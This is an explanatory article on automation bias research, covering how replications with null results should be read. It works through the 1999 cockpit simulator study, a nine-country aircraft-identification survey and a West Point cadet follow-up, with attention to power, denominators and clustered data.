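# Automation bias replications with null results: what they can and cannot show

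## What automation bias experiments measure and what it means to repeat one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than the machine's reliability and the other available evidence warrant. It is a concern wherever software advises a person who makes the final decision, such as a radiologist with a detection program, a caseworker with a risk score, or an officer with a targeting system. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a review centred on healthcare, defined it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation", a definition that later authors often quote.

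Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments on students and members of the public. Researchers have begun to repeat these experiments with people closer to the real decisions, such as officer cadets, civil servants and physicians, and some of the original effects have not reappeared. This outcome is usually called a null result, meaning that the estimated effect cannot be distinguished from zero. How much a null result matters depends on what the original experiment measured, which parts of it the replication kept, and how much data each had.

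### One trial, from first answer to last

A task from military research shows how these experiments usually work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (the nine-country study). A later team gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (the West Point study).

The participant sees a picture of an aircraft and has ten seconds, or seven in some trials, to decide whether it belongs to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The answer depends on features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail, and part of the aircraft is covered. After the first answer, a "team member" recommends an answer. The team member is described as an AI algorithm in some trials and a human analyst in others, with otherwise identical wording. Whether the recommendation is correct is random. The participant then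 keeps or changes the first answer. Each person completes ten trials, after five practice rounds with feedback. In a few trials, no advice is given and the first answer is final.

The main outcome is whether a participant's final answer differs from their first. The switching rate is the share of trials in which it does. Because a switch can make an answer better or worse, the rate alone doesn't show whether participants relied too much on the machine. To determine that, the analyst has to check whether the advice was right in the trials where it contradicted the first answer.

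A participant who follows wrong advice from a machine makes a commission error, and most advice experiments measure automation bias in this form. Refusing right advice looks like the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the report of the West Point study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) coded refusals of right advice as algorithm aversion but warned that the measure is rough, because a person who sticks to a first answer may distrust the algorithm or may just feel sure of the answer.

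A person can also make an omission error, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The aircraft task cannot detect this error. A participant who receives no advice has no chance to revise anything, so the lack of advice cannot cause a mistake.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count following wrong advice as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence available. By this definition, a pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias only if there are instruments that visibly disagree with it. This is why Kahn and colleagues counted commission errors only in the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the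 machine anyway. These two forms cannot be distinguished in an experiment that records only participants' answers.

### Four claims that share a name

Papers report at least four different things as findings about automation bias.

The simplest claim that automation bias experiments test is that people follow wrong advice from a machine, giving up a right answer they had or could have reached. The natural comparison is with people who do the same task without the machine.

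A source effect is the difference between how much people rely on advice labelled as a machine's and how much they rely on identical advice labelled as a person's.

Other claims concern moderators, which are features of the people, the task or the setting that change the size of an effect. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and discuss many possible moderators, including professional experience, knowledge of AI, workload, time pressure and the effort needed to check the advice. The central hypothesis of the nine-country study was that knowledge of AI is a moderator, with reliance on AI rising and then falling as people know more about it.

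Finally, a researcher may claim that one population relies on machines more than another. Kahn and colleagues, for example, report that cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians with some university education. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to be cadets, so such a difference may come from training, selection into the academy, or anything else that separates the groups.

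One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose an experiment produced 800 trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, with the following invented results.

| Label on the advice | Advice was | Trials | Participant changed the answer | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | wrong | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Person | wrong | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Machine | right | 200 | 110 | 55% |
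| Person | right | 200 | 110 | 55% |

When the machine was wrong, participants abandoned a correct answer 30% of the time. That is a high rate of commission errors, and it should concern anyone designing a targeting system or a diagnostic aid. But participants abandoned correct answers just as often when the wrong advice came from a person, so the source effect in these trials is zero. They were too easily swayed by advice in general.

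The same table also shows that participants rejected 90 of the machine's 200 correct recommendations. Commission errors and what Kahn and colleagues code as algorithm aversion can therefore both be common in the same group. A researcher who reported only the overall switching rate, 42.5% under either label, would have combined 110 improvements and 60 mistakes into one measure of reliance.

A replication that finds no source effect is not evidence against the claim that people follow wrong machine advice. If a replication finds no influence of AI knowledge, that result is not evidence against either that claim or a source effect.

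### The 1999 cockpit experiment

Research on automation bias began with pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulator study from 1992 in which an automated checklist wrongly told crews to shut down a healthy engine. In that study, 75% of pilots with the automated checklist shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, then ran a more controlled test with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), it was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the procedure and describes an experiment with the same design and error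 rates.

Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick while pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the rest monitored the instruments without it. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six that needed a response, creating six chances for an omission error, and gave a wrong instruction on six others, creating six chances for a commission error.

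Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though a gauge on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

The omission result has a comparison group that faced exactly the same events, so the aid probably caused the difference. The commission result has no comparison group, because students without the aid could not follow its wrong instructions. Skitka therefore presents the commission rate as a descriptive baseline. Neither result tests the source effect, because no student took advice from a person. A human assistant who called out the gauges and made the same mistakes might have misled the students just as often.

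Popular retellings tend to drop two further findings. The aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided students, because the aid was usually right. They also guessed that its instructions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it into errors even though they thought it less accurate than it was, which makes it hard to explain the whole phenomenon by excessive trust. Skitka and her colleagues leaned towards the explanation that people take the path of least mental effort and rely on the aid instead of monitoring for themselves.

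### What it means to repeat a study

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants of the same kind. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different task or a different measure. An extension to a new population repeats the original procedure with a different kind of participant. Studies often mix these types, so readers have to determine which apply to each claim.

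Skitka's second experiment came close to directly replicating one result from her first but could not test another. She used the same simulator and the same kind of aid with 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs, and varied the training and the on-screen warnings. Participants made an average of 3.25 commission errors out of six, similar to the 3.92 in the first experiment. But every participant in the second experiment had the aid, so it could not confirm or contradict the first experiment's comparison of omission errors with and without the aid (41% versus 3%).

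A conceptual replication from the same research programme tested the same hypothesis about commission errors with a different task and different participants. Professional pilots flew a realistic simulated flight to San Francisco, and Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

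A recent study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system's interface. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially where the expected collateral damage was high. This is a contrary finding on the broad question of how soldiers treat machine advice, but it is not a failed replication of any earlier experiment, because the task, stakes and participants all differ from those of the studies above.

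The West Point study is an extension because it kept the aircraft task and changed the participants. When an effect fails to reappear in an extension like this one, the original finding may have been a fluke, or it may be true of the public but not of cadets. A null result in a direct replication leaves fewer possible explanations. In a conceptual replication, it could also mean that the new task was never able to produce the effect.

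### The numbers in a replication report

Suppose somebody repeats the invented experiment and looks only at the trials with wrong advice. Participants follow the advice in 70 of 200 trials when it is labelled as coming from a machine, and in 60 of 200 when it is labelled as coming from a person. These results are enough to explain the five statistical terms used to judge replications.

The estimate is the study's best single figure for the effect. Here it is 35% minus 30%, a source effect of 5 percentage points.

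The standard error measures how far such an estimate would typically stray from the truth through the luck of who took part. For a difference between two proportions it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of trials. With 0.35, 0.30 and 200 trials each, it comes to 0.047, or 4.7 points. (The formula assumes that every trial comes from a different person. Ten trials from one person carry less information than ten trials from ten people.)

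A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above it. In the example, it runs from −4 to +14 points. If researchers ran the study many times and built an interval this way each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval here includes zero, but also 10 points, which would be a substantial source effect.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the true effect were exactly zero. In the example it is 0.29. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. A p-value of 0.29 does not mean there is a 29% chance that the effect is zero, or a 71% chance that it is real.

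Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. A researcher can calculate it from the study's design before collecting data. If the machine label truly raised the rate of following wrong advice from 30% to 35%, a study with 200 trials per label would detect it about 19% of the time. To reach 80%, a common target, the study would need nearly 1,400 trials per label.

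The cockpit experiment shows how much easier it is to detect a large effect. The aided students missed an average of 2.26 more of the six events than the unaided students. From the published means and test statistic, the standard error of that difference is about 0.34 and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 2.9 events (own calculation). If the aid had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in a million experiments. Eighty students were more than enough to detect this effect, but would have been far too few to detect a source effect of five percentage points.

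### The inference that goes wrong

A replication can be non-significant even when the effect is real. In the invented repeat, the estimated source effect was 5 points, but the result was not significant. If the true effect were 5 points, about four out of five repeats of that size would be non-significant. People often conclude from such a result that the effect found in the first study is not real, and in each of these repeats that conclusion would be wrong.

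The early literature includes a case of treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no effect. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, found no significant difference in errors, and concluded that a second crew member "had no impact" on commission errors. From the spread of scores, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38 errors (own calculation). If a second person prevented half an error out of six, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. If a second person prevented one whole error, the chance would be nearly three in four. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to ruling out a modest benefit from a second crew member, which might be worth having in a cockpit.

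The non-significant result is still informative. With that standard error, it puts any benefit above roughly one and a half errors outside the 95% interval, so it is evidence against the idea that a co-pilot solves most of the problem. Equivalence tests and Bayes factors, two methods for weighing evidence that an effect is absent or negligible, make this kind of statement exact.

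## Check whether the second study tested the same effect

A null result counts against an earlier finding only if both studies tested the same effect. The nine-country study and the West Point study share a task, a topic and an author, but they could still have tested different claims. A reader therefore has to check what each one measured, who the participants were, and what denominator it used.

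### The nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. In total, 9,016 people completed 90,160 trials.

The researchers varied the source of the advice, whether the advice was correct, and a line about how much testing the source had been through (the testing label). They described a well-tested algorithm or analyst as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and a poorly tested one as "still undergoing testing".

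Horowitz and Kahn made four predictions:

- Reliance on AI rises and then falls as people's background in AI grows.
- People who trust AI more rely on it more.
- People rely more on a source with more testing behind it.
- People who are better at the task change their answers less.

Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the trials with advice. The testing label raised the switching rate by a small but clear amount, 1.7 percentage points for AI advice and 1.6 points for human advice. Switching also varied with skill. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched in over 25% of trials with AI advice, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. For AI background, the subject of the main hypothesis, the predicted switching rate rose from 20% for people with the lowest scores to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the highest.

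The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn report that people who trusted AI more switched more often, but in their four regression models of AI background, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative.

The source effect depended on how well tested the source was, so it was not a simple preference for machines. Participants switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm when the source was well tested, and less often when it was poorly tested. These differences partly cancel out when averaged over both testing labels.

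One regression in the paper seems to show a general preference for AI advice, with a coefficient of 4.5 points, but nearly all of this could come from trials without advice. The regression covers all 90,160 trials, including about 10,000 in which people received no advice and so could not switch. It therefore compares AI advice with a mixture of human advice and no advice. If people switched in exactly 23% of trials under either label, the mixture would average about 18%, and the AI label would appear to add between 4 and 5 points (own calculation). A later team trying to reproduce a 4.5-point source effect would probably find no effect, even if the original data were entirely correct.

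### The West Point study

The cadets came from an introductory international relations course that every student at the academy must take. The course director emailed 529 of them and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for completing the survey. Of these, 236 (44.6%) completed it.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 respondents in the nine-country data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested the hypothesis that cadets would show more automation bias than these civilians, because officers feel pressure to decide quickly and may lack the technical knowledge to see an AI system's limits. A competing hypothesis was that cadets would show less, because of their training. They also tested whether cadets would show less algorithm aversion.

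These are hypotheses about a difference between populations. Kahn and colleagues did not set out to repeat the nine-country findings and do not present any result as a failed replication. A reader looking for failed replications in the paper has to construct them from results reported for another purpose.

In the main analysis, which covered only the easier trials, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The gap remained in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI.

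Three other results look like nulls:

- Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.
- Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with human advice, a difference that was not significant.
- AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

Cadets switched significantly more often when the source was labeled well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%).

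Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and they suggest training as the likely reason, though they acknowledge that their design cannot prove this. But the cadets switched less often than the civilians in every condition, including those with human advice, so they may simply be less willing to revise an answer, whoever gives the advice. The analysis of wrong advice cannot rule this out, because it includes only advice from the AI.

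### What changed between the studies

The aircraft task stayed the same, along with its ten trials and the wording of the advice. Much else changed.

| | Nine-country study | West Point study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9,016 adults in nine countries | 236 cadets at one US academy, compared with 702 of the original respondents |
| Year of data | 2022 | 2025 for cadets, 2022 for civilians |
| Practice accuracy | 53% | 77% for cadets, 52% for civilians |
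| Weights in the AI background index | Knowledge 1/5, familiarity 2/5, experience 2/5 | 1/3 each |
| Items on AI experience | Programming, use of AI applications | The same, plus a degree in science or engineering |
| Main outcome | Any change of answer | Following wrong AI advice in the easier trials |
| Model for AI background | Curve, fitted to 26,214 trials with AI advice | Straight line, fitted to 870 trials with wrong AI advice, cadets and civilians together |

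Some of these changes matter little. Kahn and colleagues gave knowledge more weight because their quiz questions were no longer too hard for almost everyone: 14% of cadets answered both correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original respondents. With the new weights, the average index is 0.41 for cadets and 0.25 for civilians. Applying the old weights to the published averages gives 0.39 and 0.25 (own calculation), so the reweighting hardly changes how the groups compare. But it does change individual scores, so a score of 0.3 means something slightly different in each paper.

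The change of outcome is more serious. The original finding on AI background concerned how often people changed their answers after AI advice, for better or worse. The later regression tested whether AI background predicted following wrong advice. AI background could affect one outcome and not the other, for example if people who know more about AI accept more of its right advice but no more of its wrong advice. The later model also tested for a steady rise or fall, and a straight line fitted to a relationship that rises and then falls can come out nearly flat. The null result on AI background in the West Point study therefore does not test the original claim.

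The time between the two surveys is also hard to dismiss, because ChatGPT appeared in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the years are comparable, since identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. The civilian data cannot show how young civilians would have behaved in 2025.

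The difference in practice accuracy affects what the task measures. The practice rounds had no time limit and nothing obscured the aircraft, so they show what participants could do in good conditions. The civilians scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that many of them never learned to tell the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing and follows wrong advice swaps one guess for another, while a cadet who has matched the wing and tail to the guide and then follows wrong advice abandons an answer they had good reason to believe. Both count as the same error in the data, but only the cadet's clearly fits the definition of automation bias.

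The 702 people in the civilian comparison group also showed no significant differences. They switched in 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice, and in 11.7% of trials with a well-tested source and 11.4% with a poorly tested one. Kahn and colleagues note, however, that both differences were significant in the full sample.

This analysis reuses answers from 702 of the 9,016 people in the original sample, so it isn't a replication, which would need new data. A reader could easily mistake it for a failed replication because it appears in a new paper beside new data. Cutting a sample from 9,016 people to 702 will often make a small effect non-significant, even if the effect is the same size in everyone.

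### The same errors over different denominators

Kahn and colleagues report two rates for how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier trials. For civilians, the rate is 9.0%, and the rate predicted by their regression is 18.2%. For cadets, the corresponding rates are 3.9% and 8.3%. The two rates within each group differ because they have different denominators.

The lower percentages seem to be calculated from all easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The 702 civilians each completed five easier trials, 3,510 in all, and about 45% of trials came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the published analysis. The same calculation for cadets gives about 520, close to the published 516. The regression includes only trials with wrong advice. If the advice was wrong half the time,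 the rates in those trials were about 18.0% and 7.8%, which nearly match the regression's predictions.

The ideal denominator would be even smaller, because wrong advice can only mislead people whose first answer was right. The paper does not report how often first answers were right in these trials. As a rough estimate, the last row of this table assumes they were right as often as during practice.

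| Trials in the denominator | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Trials with wrong AI advice, assuming half | 143 of 796 (18.0%) | 20 of 258 (7.8%) |
| Trials with wrong AI advice after a right first answer, estimated | 143 of 414 (35%) | 20 of 199 (10%) |

The number of errors is the same in every row, but the gap between the groups grows from 5 points to about 24. Suppose a new team finds that nurses follow 9% of an AI's wrong recommendations. If the team compared that rate with the published 9.0%, the nurses would seem to err as often as the civilians. But the civilians' rate is about 18% when measured the same way, so the nurses' rate would be about half as high.

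The denominators are a worse problem for the paper's null result on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but that filter should have left about half as many trials as they report. The counts of aversion also look too high. If half the advice was right, the civilians had about 796 trials with right advice, and 718 of those (90%) were counted as aversion. For cadets, the count was 229 of about 258 trials (89%).

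People who were right 77% of the time in practice would rarely have had correct advice to reject, because correct advice would usually have matched their own answer. The most likely explanation is that the coding treated every unchanged answer as a rejection. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

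A rough correction assumes that first answers were as accurate as practice answers. On that assumption, right advice contradicted the civilians about 382 times, and they rejected it about 304 times, or 80%. It contradicted the cadets about 59 times, and they rejected it about 30 times, or 51% (own calculation). These estimates are fragile, especially for cadets, because they would change a lot if the split between right and wrong advice were slightly uneven. But they show that two groups with very different rates of rejection could produce the nearly equal percentages in the paper, so the null result on algorithm aversion is not good evidence that cadets and civilians reject right advice equally often.

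A third discrepancy, in the overall switching rates, has no clear explanation. The paper's text gives 0.116 for civilians and 0.065 for cadets, but its tables of descriptive statistics give 0.23 and 0.14. Counting the trials without advice as trials without a switch would lower the rates in the tables only to about 0.20 and 0.12.

Another possibility is that the rates in the text divide the switches under each label by all trials with advice, instead of by the trials with that label. If so, the rates for AI and human advice should add up to the overall rate in the tables, and so should the rates for well-tested and poorly tested sources. For civilians, the sums are 0.232 and 0.231, which match the overall rate. For cadets, they are 0.126 and 0.131, which differ from each other and from the 0.14 in the table. Settling the question would require the trial-level data.

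Cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians in both the text and the tables, so the discrepancy between the two sets of figures doesn't affect the comparison between the groups. It does make comparisons with the nine-country study less reliable. The testing label raised the cadets' switching rate by 3.9 points, compared with 1.7 points in the nine-country study, but the cadets' figure comes from the text, where rates are about half those in the tables. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a reader can conclude that the effect reappeared in cadets but not how many points larger it was.

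### What else a null result puts to the test

Even when two studies measure the same effect in the same way, a null result can come from a failed auxiliary assumption rather than a false hypothesis. Auxiliary assumptions are the conditions that must hold before the hypothesis predicts anything about the data. In an experiment on the source effect, participants have to pay attention, notice the label and believe it. The task also has to leave them room to err, because people who are certain of every answer will ignore advice from any source.

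The hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions together predict a difference in switching. If the difference does not appear, at least one of them is false, but the result does not show which. Earp and Trafimow (2015) apply this reasoning to failed replications in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*. They suggest asking how much a failure should lower confidence in the original finding, instead of whether it refutes that finding.

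An invented example shows how much the auxiliary assumptions matter. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a source effect exists, and then a replication gives a null result. If the effect exists and all the auxiliary assumptions held, the replication had a 90% chance of detecting it. If any assumption failed, or if there is no effect, the replication had only a 5% chance of giving a significant result.

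A reader who was certain of the auxiliary assumptions should now be about 30% confident in the effect. A reader who thought they had a 70% chance of being true should still be about 60% confident, because the same data are much weaker evidence against the effect when the procedure may not have worked.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a researcher who dislikes a null result can always suggest that the participants were bored. But the difficulty is real. *What does it take to falsify a psychological theory?* (Robinson, Williams and Brady, 2022) shows that auxiliary assumptions enter at different stages of testing a theory and that researchers find them extremely hard to track.

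Earp and Trafimow have argued elsewhere that replication depends more on auxiliary assumptions than on theory, and that it can succeed without a well-specified theory. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Self-Refuting Straw Man*, replied that these two claims undermine each other. For someone reading a null result, it is more useful to ask whether there is evidence about a particular assumption apart from the null itself.

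A positive control can supply such evidence. It is a part of a study in which an effect should appear if the procedure works, like the control line on a home pregnancy test. If the line is missing, the test was faulty and a negative result is uninformative. In the invented example, suppose a second, well-established effect did appear in the replication and raised the reader's confidence in the auxiliary assumptions from 70% to 95%. The null result should then reduce the reader's confidence in the source effect to about 38%, instead of 60%.

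The West Point study contains something close to a positive control, although an unplanned one. Cadets responded to the testing label, which appeared in the same short message as the words identifying the source as an algorithm or an analyst. So some of them must have read the message and taken it seriously, and they were unsure enough of their answers to be swayed by advice. Their practice accuracy of 77% also shows that they understood the task. General inattention is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a difference between AI and human advice.

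The testing label is a limited control. Cadets could have noticed that a source was well tested without caring about, or remembering, whether it was a person. Asking them afterwards who had given the advice would have checked this directly. The testing label's effect also doesn't show that the study could detect a smaller one. And it doesn't support the null result on AI background, which depends on whether the survey questions measured that background well.

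The civilian comparison group fails the same check. The testing label made no detectable difference to the 702 young civilians, and they scored close to chance in practice. The group may have been too small to show such a modest effect, or many of its members may have been answering without paying attention. Either way, the lack of a source effect is weak evidence that young civilians treat human and AI advice alike.

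Positive findings also depend on auxiliary assumptions, such as that participants could do the task. Practice accuracy in the whole nine-country sample was only 53%, so this assumption is in doubt for the original results too. A replication with more capable participants may be a better test of automation bias than the original study. If its results differ, the original task may have measured how people behave when they are guessing.

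### Whether the West Point study is a replication

Researchers disagree about what makes one study a replication of another, and the definition they choose affects what the cadets' results can show about the nine-country study.

In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study "for which any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim, rejecting the usual view that it means repeating the original procedure. The result must raise confidence in the claim if it agrees and lower it if it disagrees. If researchers would count agreement as support but dismiss disagreement, they are testing only how far the claim generalises.

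By this definition, the West Point study replicates the nine-country study's claim about the testing label, but not some of its other claims. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people would rely more on a well-tested source, and the later study used the same wording and recorded the same behaviour. They had also argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform this task differently, so they could hardly have dismissed a null result among cadets as irrelevant. The prediction could therefore have failed, but the West Point study found the predicted effect.

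The source effect is a weaker case. The nine-country study found that the preferred source depended on the testing label, so a small average difference between AI and human advice would fit its results. A test of the same effect would compare all four combinations of source and testing label among cadets. Kahn and colleagues plot the rates for these combinations and describe the AI algorithm as the more persuasive source, especially when it was well tested. In the nine-country study, the well-tested human had the most influence. The pattern may have changed, but Kahn and colleagues report no test of the change.

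The later regression could not test the original curve for AI background because its model did not include a curve. The nine-country study did not compare cadets with civilians, so the later comparison tested a new claim.

Nosek and Errington advise researchers to decide whether a study is a replication before they see its results. Otherwise a supporter of the original claim can call a success a replication and a failure an extension, and a critic can do the reverse. This could happen with the West Point paper. Its authors now give reasons to expect cadets to differ from the public, such as military training and courses on AI, although two of them had earlier defended using the public as a substitute. They may well be right to have changed their minds, but the new position would also make it easier to explain away the absence of any original effect among cadets.

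Differences that seem irrelevant sometimes turn out to matter. Nosek and Errington describe an experiment by Otto Loewi which showed that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart. Other scientists could not reproduce the result, and at times neither could Loewi. Much later, it emerged that he had first used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond less to the chemical. Further experiments confirmed this explanation. Nobody has yet run a similar test on cadets, for example by comparing them before and after their AI training.

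Machery offers a stricter test in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). He separates the components of an experiment that researchers treat as random, meaning they sample them from a larger set, from those they hold fixed. Participants are usually random, since researchers care about the population they came from, while the wording of an instruction is often fixed. On this account, a replication draws a new sample of the random components and keeps the fixed ones, to assess whether the original experiment was reliable.

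The cadets come from a different and much narrower population than the one Horowitz and Kahn studied. By Machery's test, then, the West Point study is not a replication of any of the nine-country findings, including the effect of the testing label. If the label had made no difference to cadets, that would have been a finding about cadets, and the original experiment could still have been reliable.

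Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery's account is too restrictive about the generalisations that replications can support. Matarese's *Against the Resampling Account of Replication* defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replications, which Machery wants to abandon.

Researchers who sort many studies use simpler rules. To find replications of influential medical studies, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* required a match on four components: the patients' condition, the treatment, the comparison and the general form of the outcome. Differences in dose usually didn't matter, and neither did the patients' country. For the effect of the testing label, the treatment, comparison and outcome match under this rule. The population also matches if being a cadet is more like living in another country, which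 the rule ignores, than like having another disease, which it counts.

The answer depends on how widely the original claim was meant to apply. The cadets' behaviour is relevant if Horowitz and Kahn were describing how people in general respond to advice, but much less so if they were describing the adult public of nine countries. A new sample of young, university-educated adults from the same countries, doing the same task with the same outcome measure, would avoid this problem, and a null result among them would be much harder to explain away.

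## Work out how much data there is

The West Point study's tables list 2,360 observations for cadets, but these came from 236 cadets who each completed ten trials. The amount of information usually lies between two such numbers, and it can be smaller still if the participants saw only a few images or rarely made the error in question.

### Trials are not people

Each participant filled in the questionnaire about AI once, but when Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians on eight AI-related measures, they entered every person's score ten times, once per trial. The copies add no information, yet they shrink the standard error by a factor of √10, about 3.2. The t-statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is therefore about 3.2 times too large. Most of the eight differences remain statistically significant after correction, but the difference in attitudes to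 AI does not. Its published t-statistic of 5.52 (p < 0.001) falls to about 1.75, with a p-value of about 0.08 (own calculation).

One person's answers to different trials are partly correlated. Some people are more easily swayed than others, but a cadet may still err on one aircraft and not on the next. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike two answers from the same person are. If a tenth of cadets followed wrong advice in 30% of trials and the rest did so in 1%, the overall rate would be 3.9% and ρ would be about 0.2.

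Suppose each person gives m answers, each with variance v. If the answers were independent, the variance of their total would be m × v. Correlation adds ρ × v for every ordered pair of different answers, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs, so the variance of the total is

m × v × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repeated answers from the same people inflate the variance of an estimate. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. Kahn and colleagues do not report ρ, so this table uses two plausible values (own calculation).

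| Cadets' trials | Answers per cadet | Design effect, ρ = 0.1 | Design effect, ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 516 easier trials with AI advice | 2.2 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 380 to 460 |
| 2,072 trials with any advice | 8.8 | 1.78 | 3.33 | 620 to 1,170 |

The formula assumes that everyone gives the same number of answers. In the aircraft task, the number of easier trials with AI advice, out of five, varied randomly between cadets, and cadets with more of these trials have more weight in the result. Allowing for this raises the design effects in the first row to about 1.18 and 1.53.

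Each extra trial from the same person adds less information than the one before. However many trials a person completes, their answers never carry more information than 1/ρ independent answers, or ten at ρ = 0.1 and about three at ρ = 0.3. In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) note that most discussion of power considers only the number of participants and assumes that each completes enough trials. They examine how the number of participants and the number of trials together affect power.

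The design effect applies to comparisons between people, such as cadets and civilians. The source effect is a comparison within people, because each participant gets advice under both labels. A participant who switches readily does so under both, and that tendency cancels out of the difference. If everyone has equal numbers of trials under each label, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so treating the trials as independent makes the standard error slightly too large. But if the effect itself differs from person to person, the number of people matters again.

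### Two tests of one gap

Kahn and colleagues tested whether cadets and civilians differed in how often they followed wrong AI advice. A chi-square test on the counts, which treats every trial as independent, gave 13.54. The square root, 3.7, is roughly the number of standard errors between the groups. They also ran a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by participant, which allows one person's answers to be correlated. The coefficient was −0.937 with a standard error of 0.371, so the odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower for cadets. With clustering, the gap is only 2.5 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.01 instead of about 0.0002.

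Clustering accounts for only part of the drop. The regression covers only trials with wrong advice, about one per person, so the design effect would be below 1.3 even at ρ = 0.3. The regression also has far fewer trials, 870 against 2,108, but this matters less than it seems to because most of the missing trials had right advice and could not contain the error. For wrong advice alone, the estimated counts are 20 errors in 258 trials for cadets and 143 in 796 for civilians. An unadjusted comparison of these counts has a standard error of 0.25 on the regression's scale, and the groups are still 3.8 standard errors apart (own calculation).

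The other characteristics in the model (the covariates) probably explain much of the rest. Cadets scored higher than civilians in practice and on AI background, and more of them were men. Separating being a cadet from all of these leaves less information about each. The regression is still the better guide to the strength of the evidence, but a reader can't work out ρ by comparing the two tests.

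### A few images are a small sample too

The stimuli in an experiment, such as images or patient cases, are usually a sample from a larger population that researchers want to draw conclusions about, just as the participants are. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) describes a hypothetical brain-imaging experiment that compares responses to "chair", "house" and "tree" with responses to "run", "pay" and "speak". The researchers want to report a difference between nouns and verbs, but a standard analysis supports a conclusion only about those six words.

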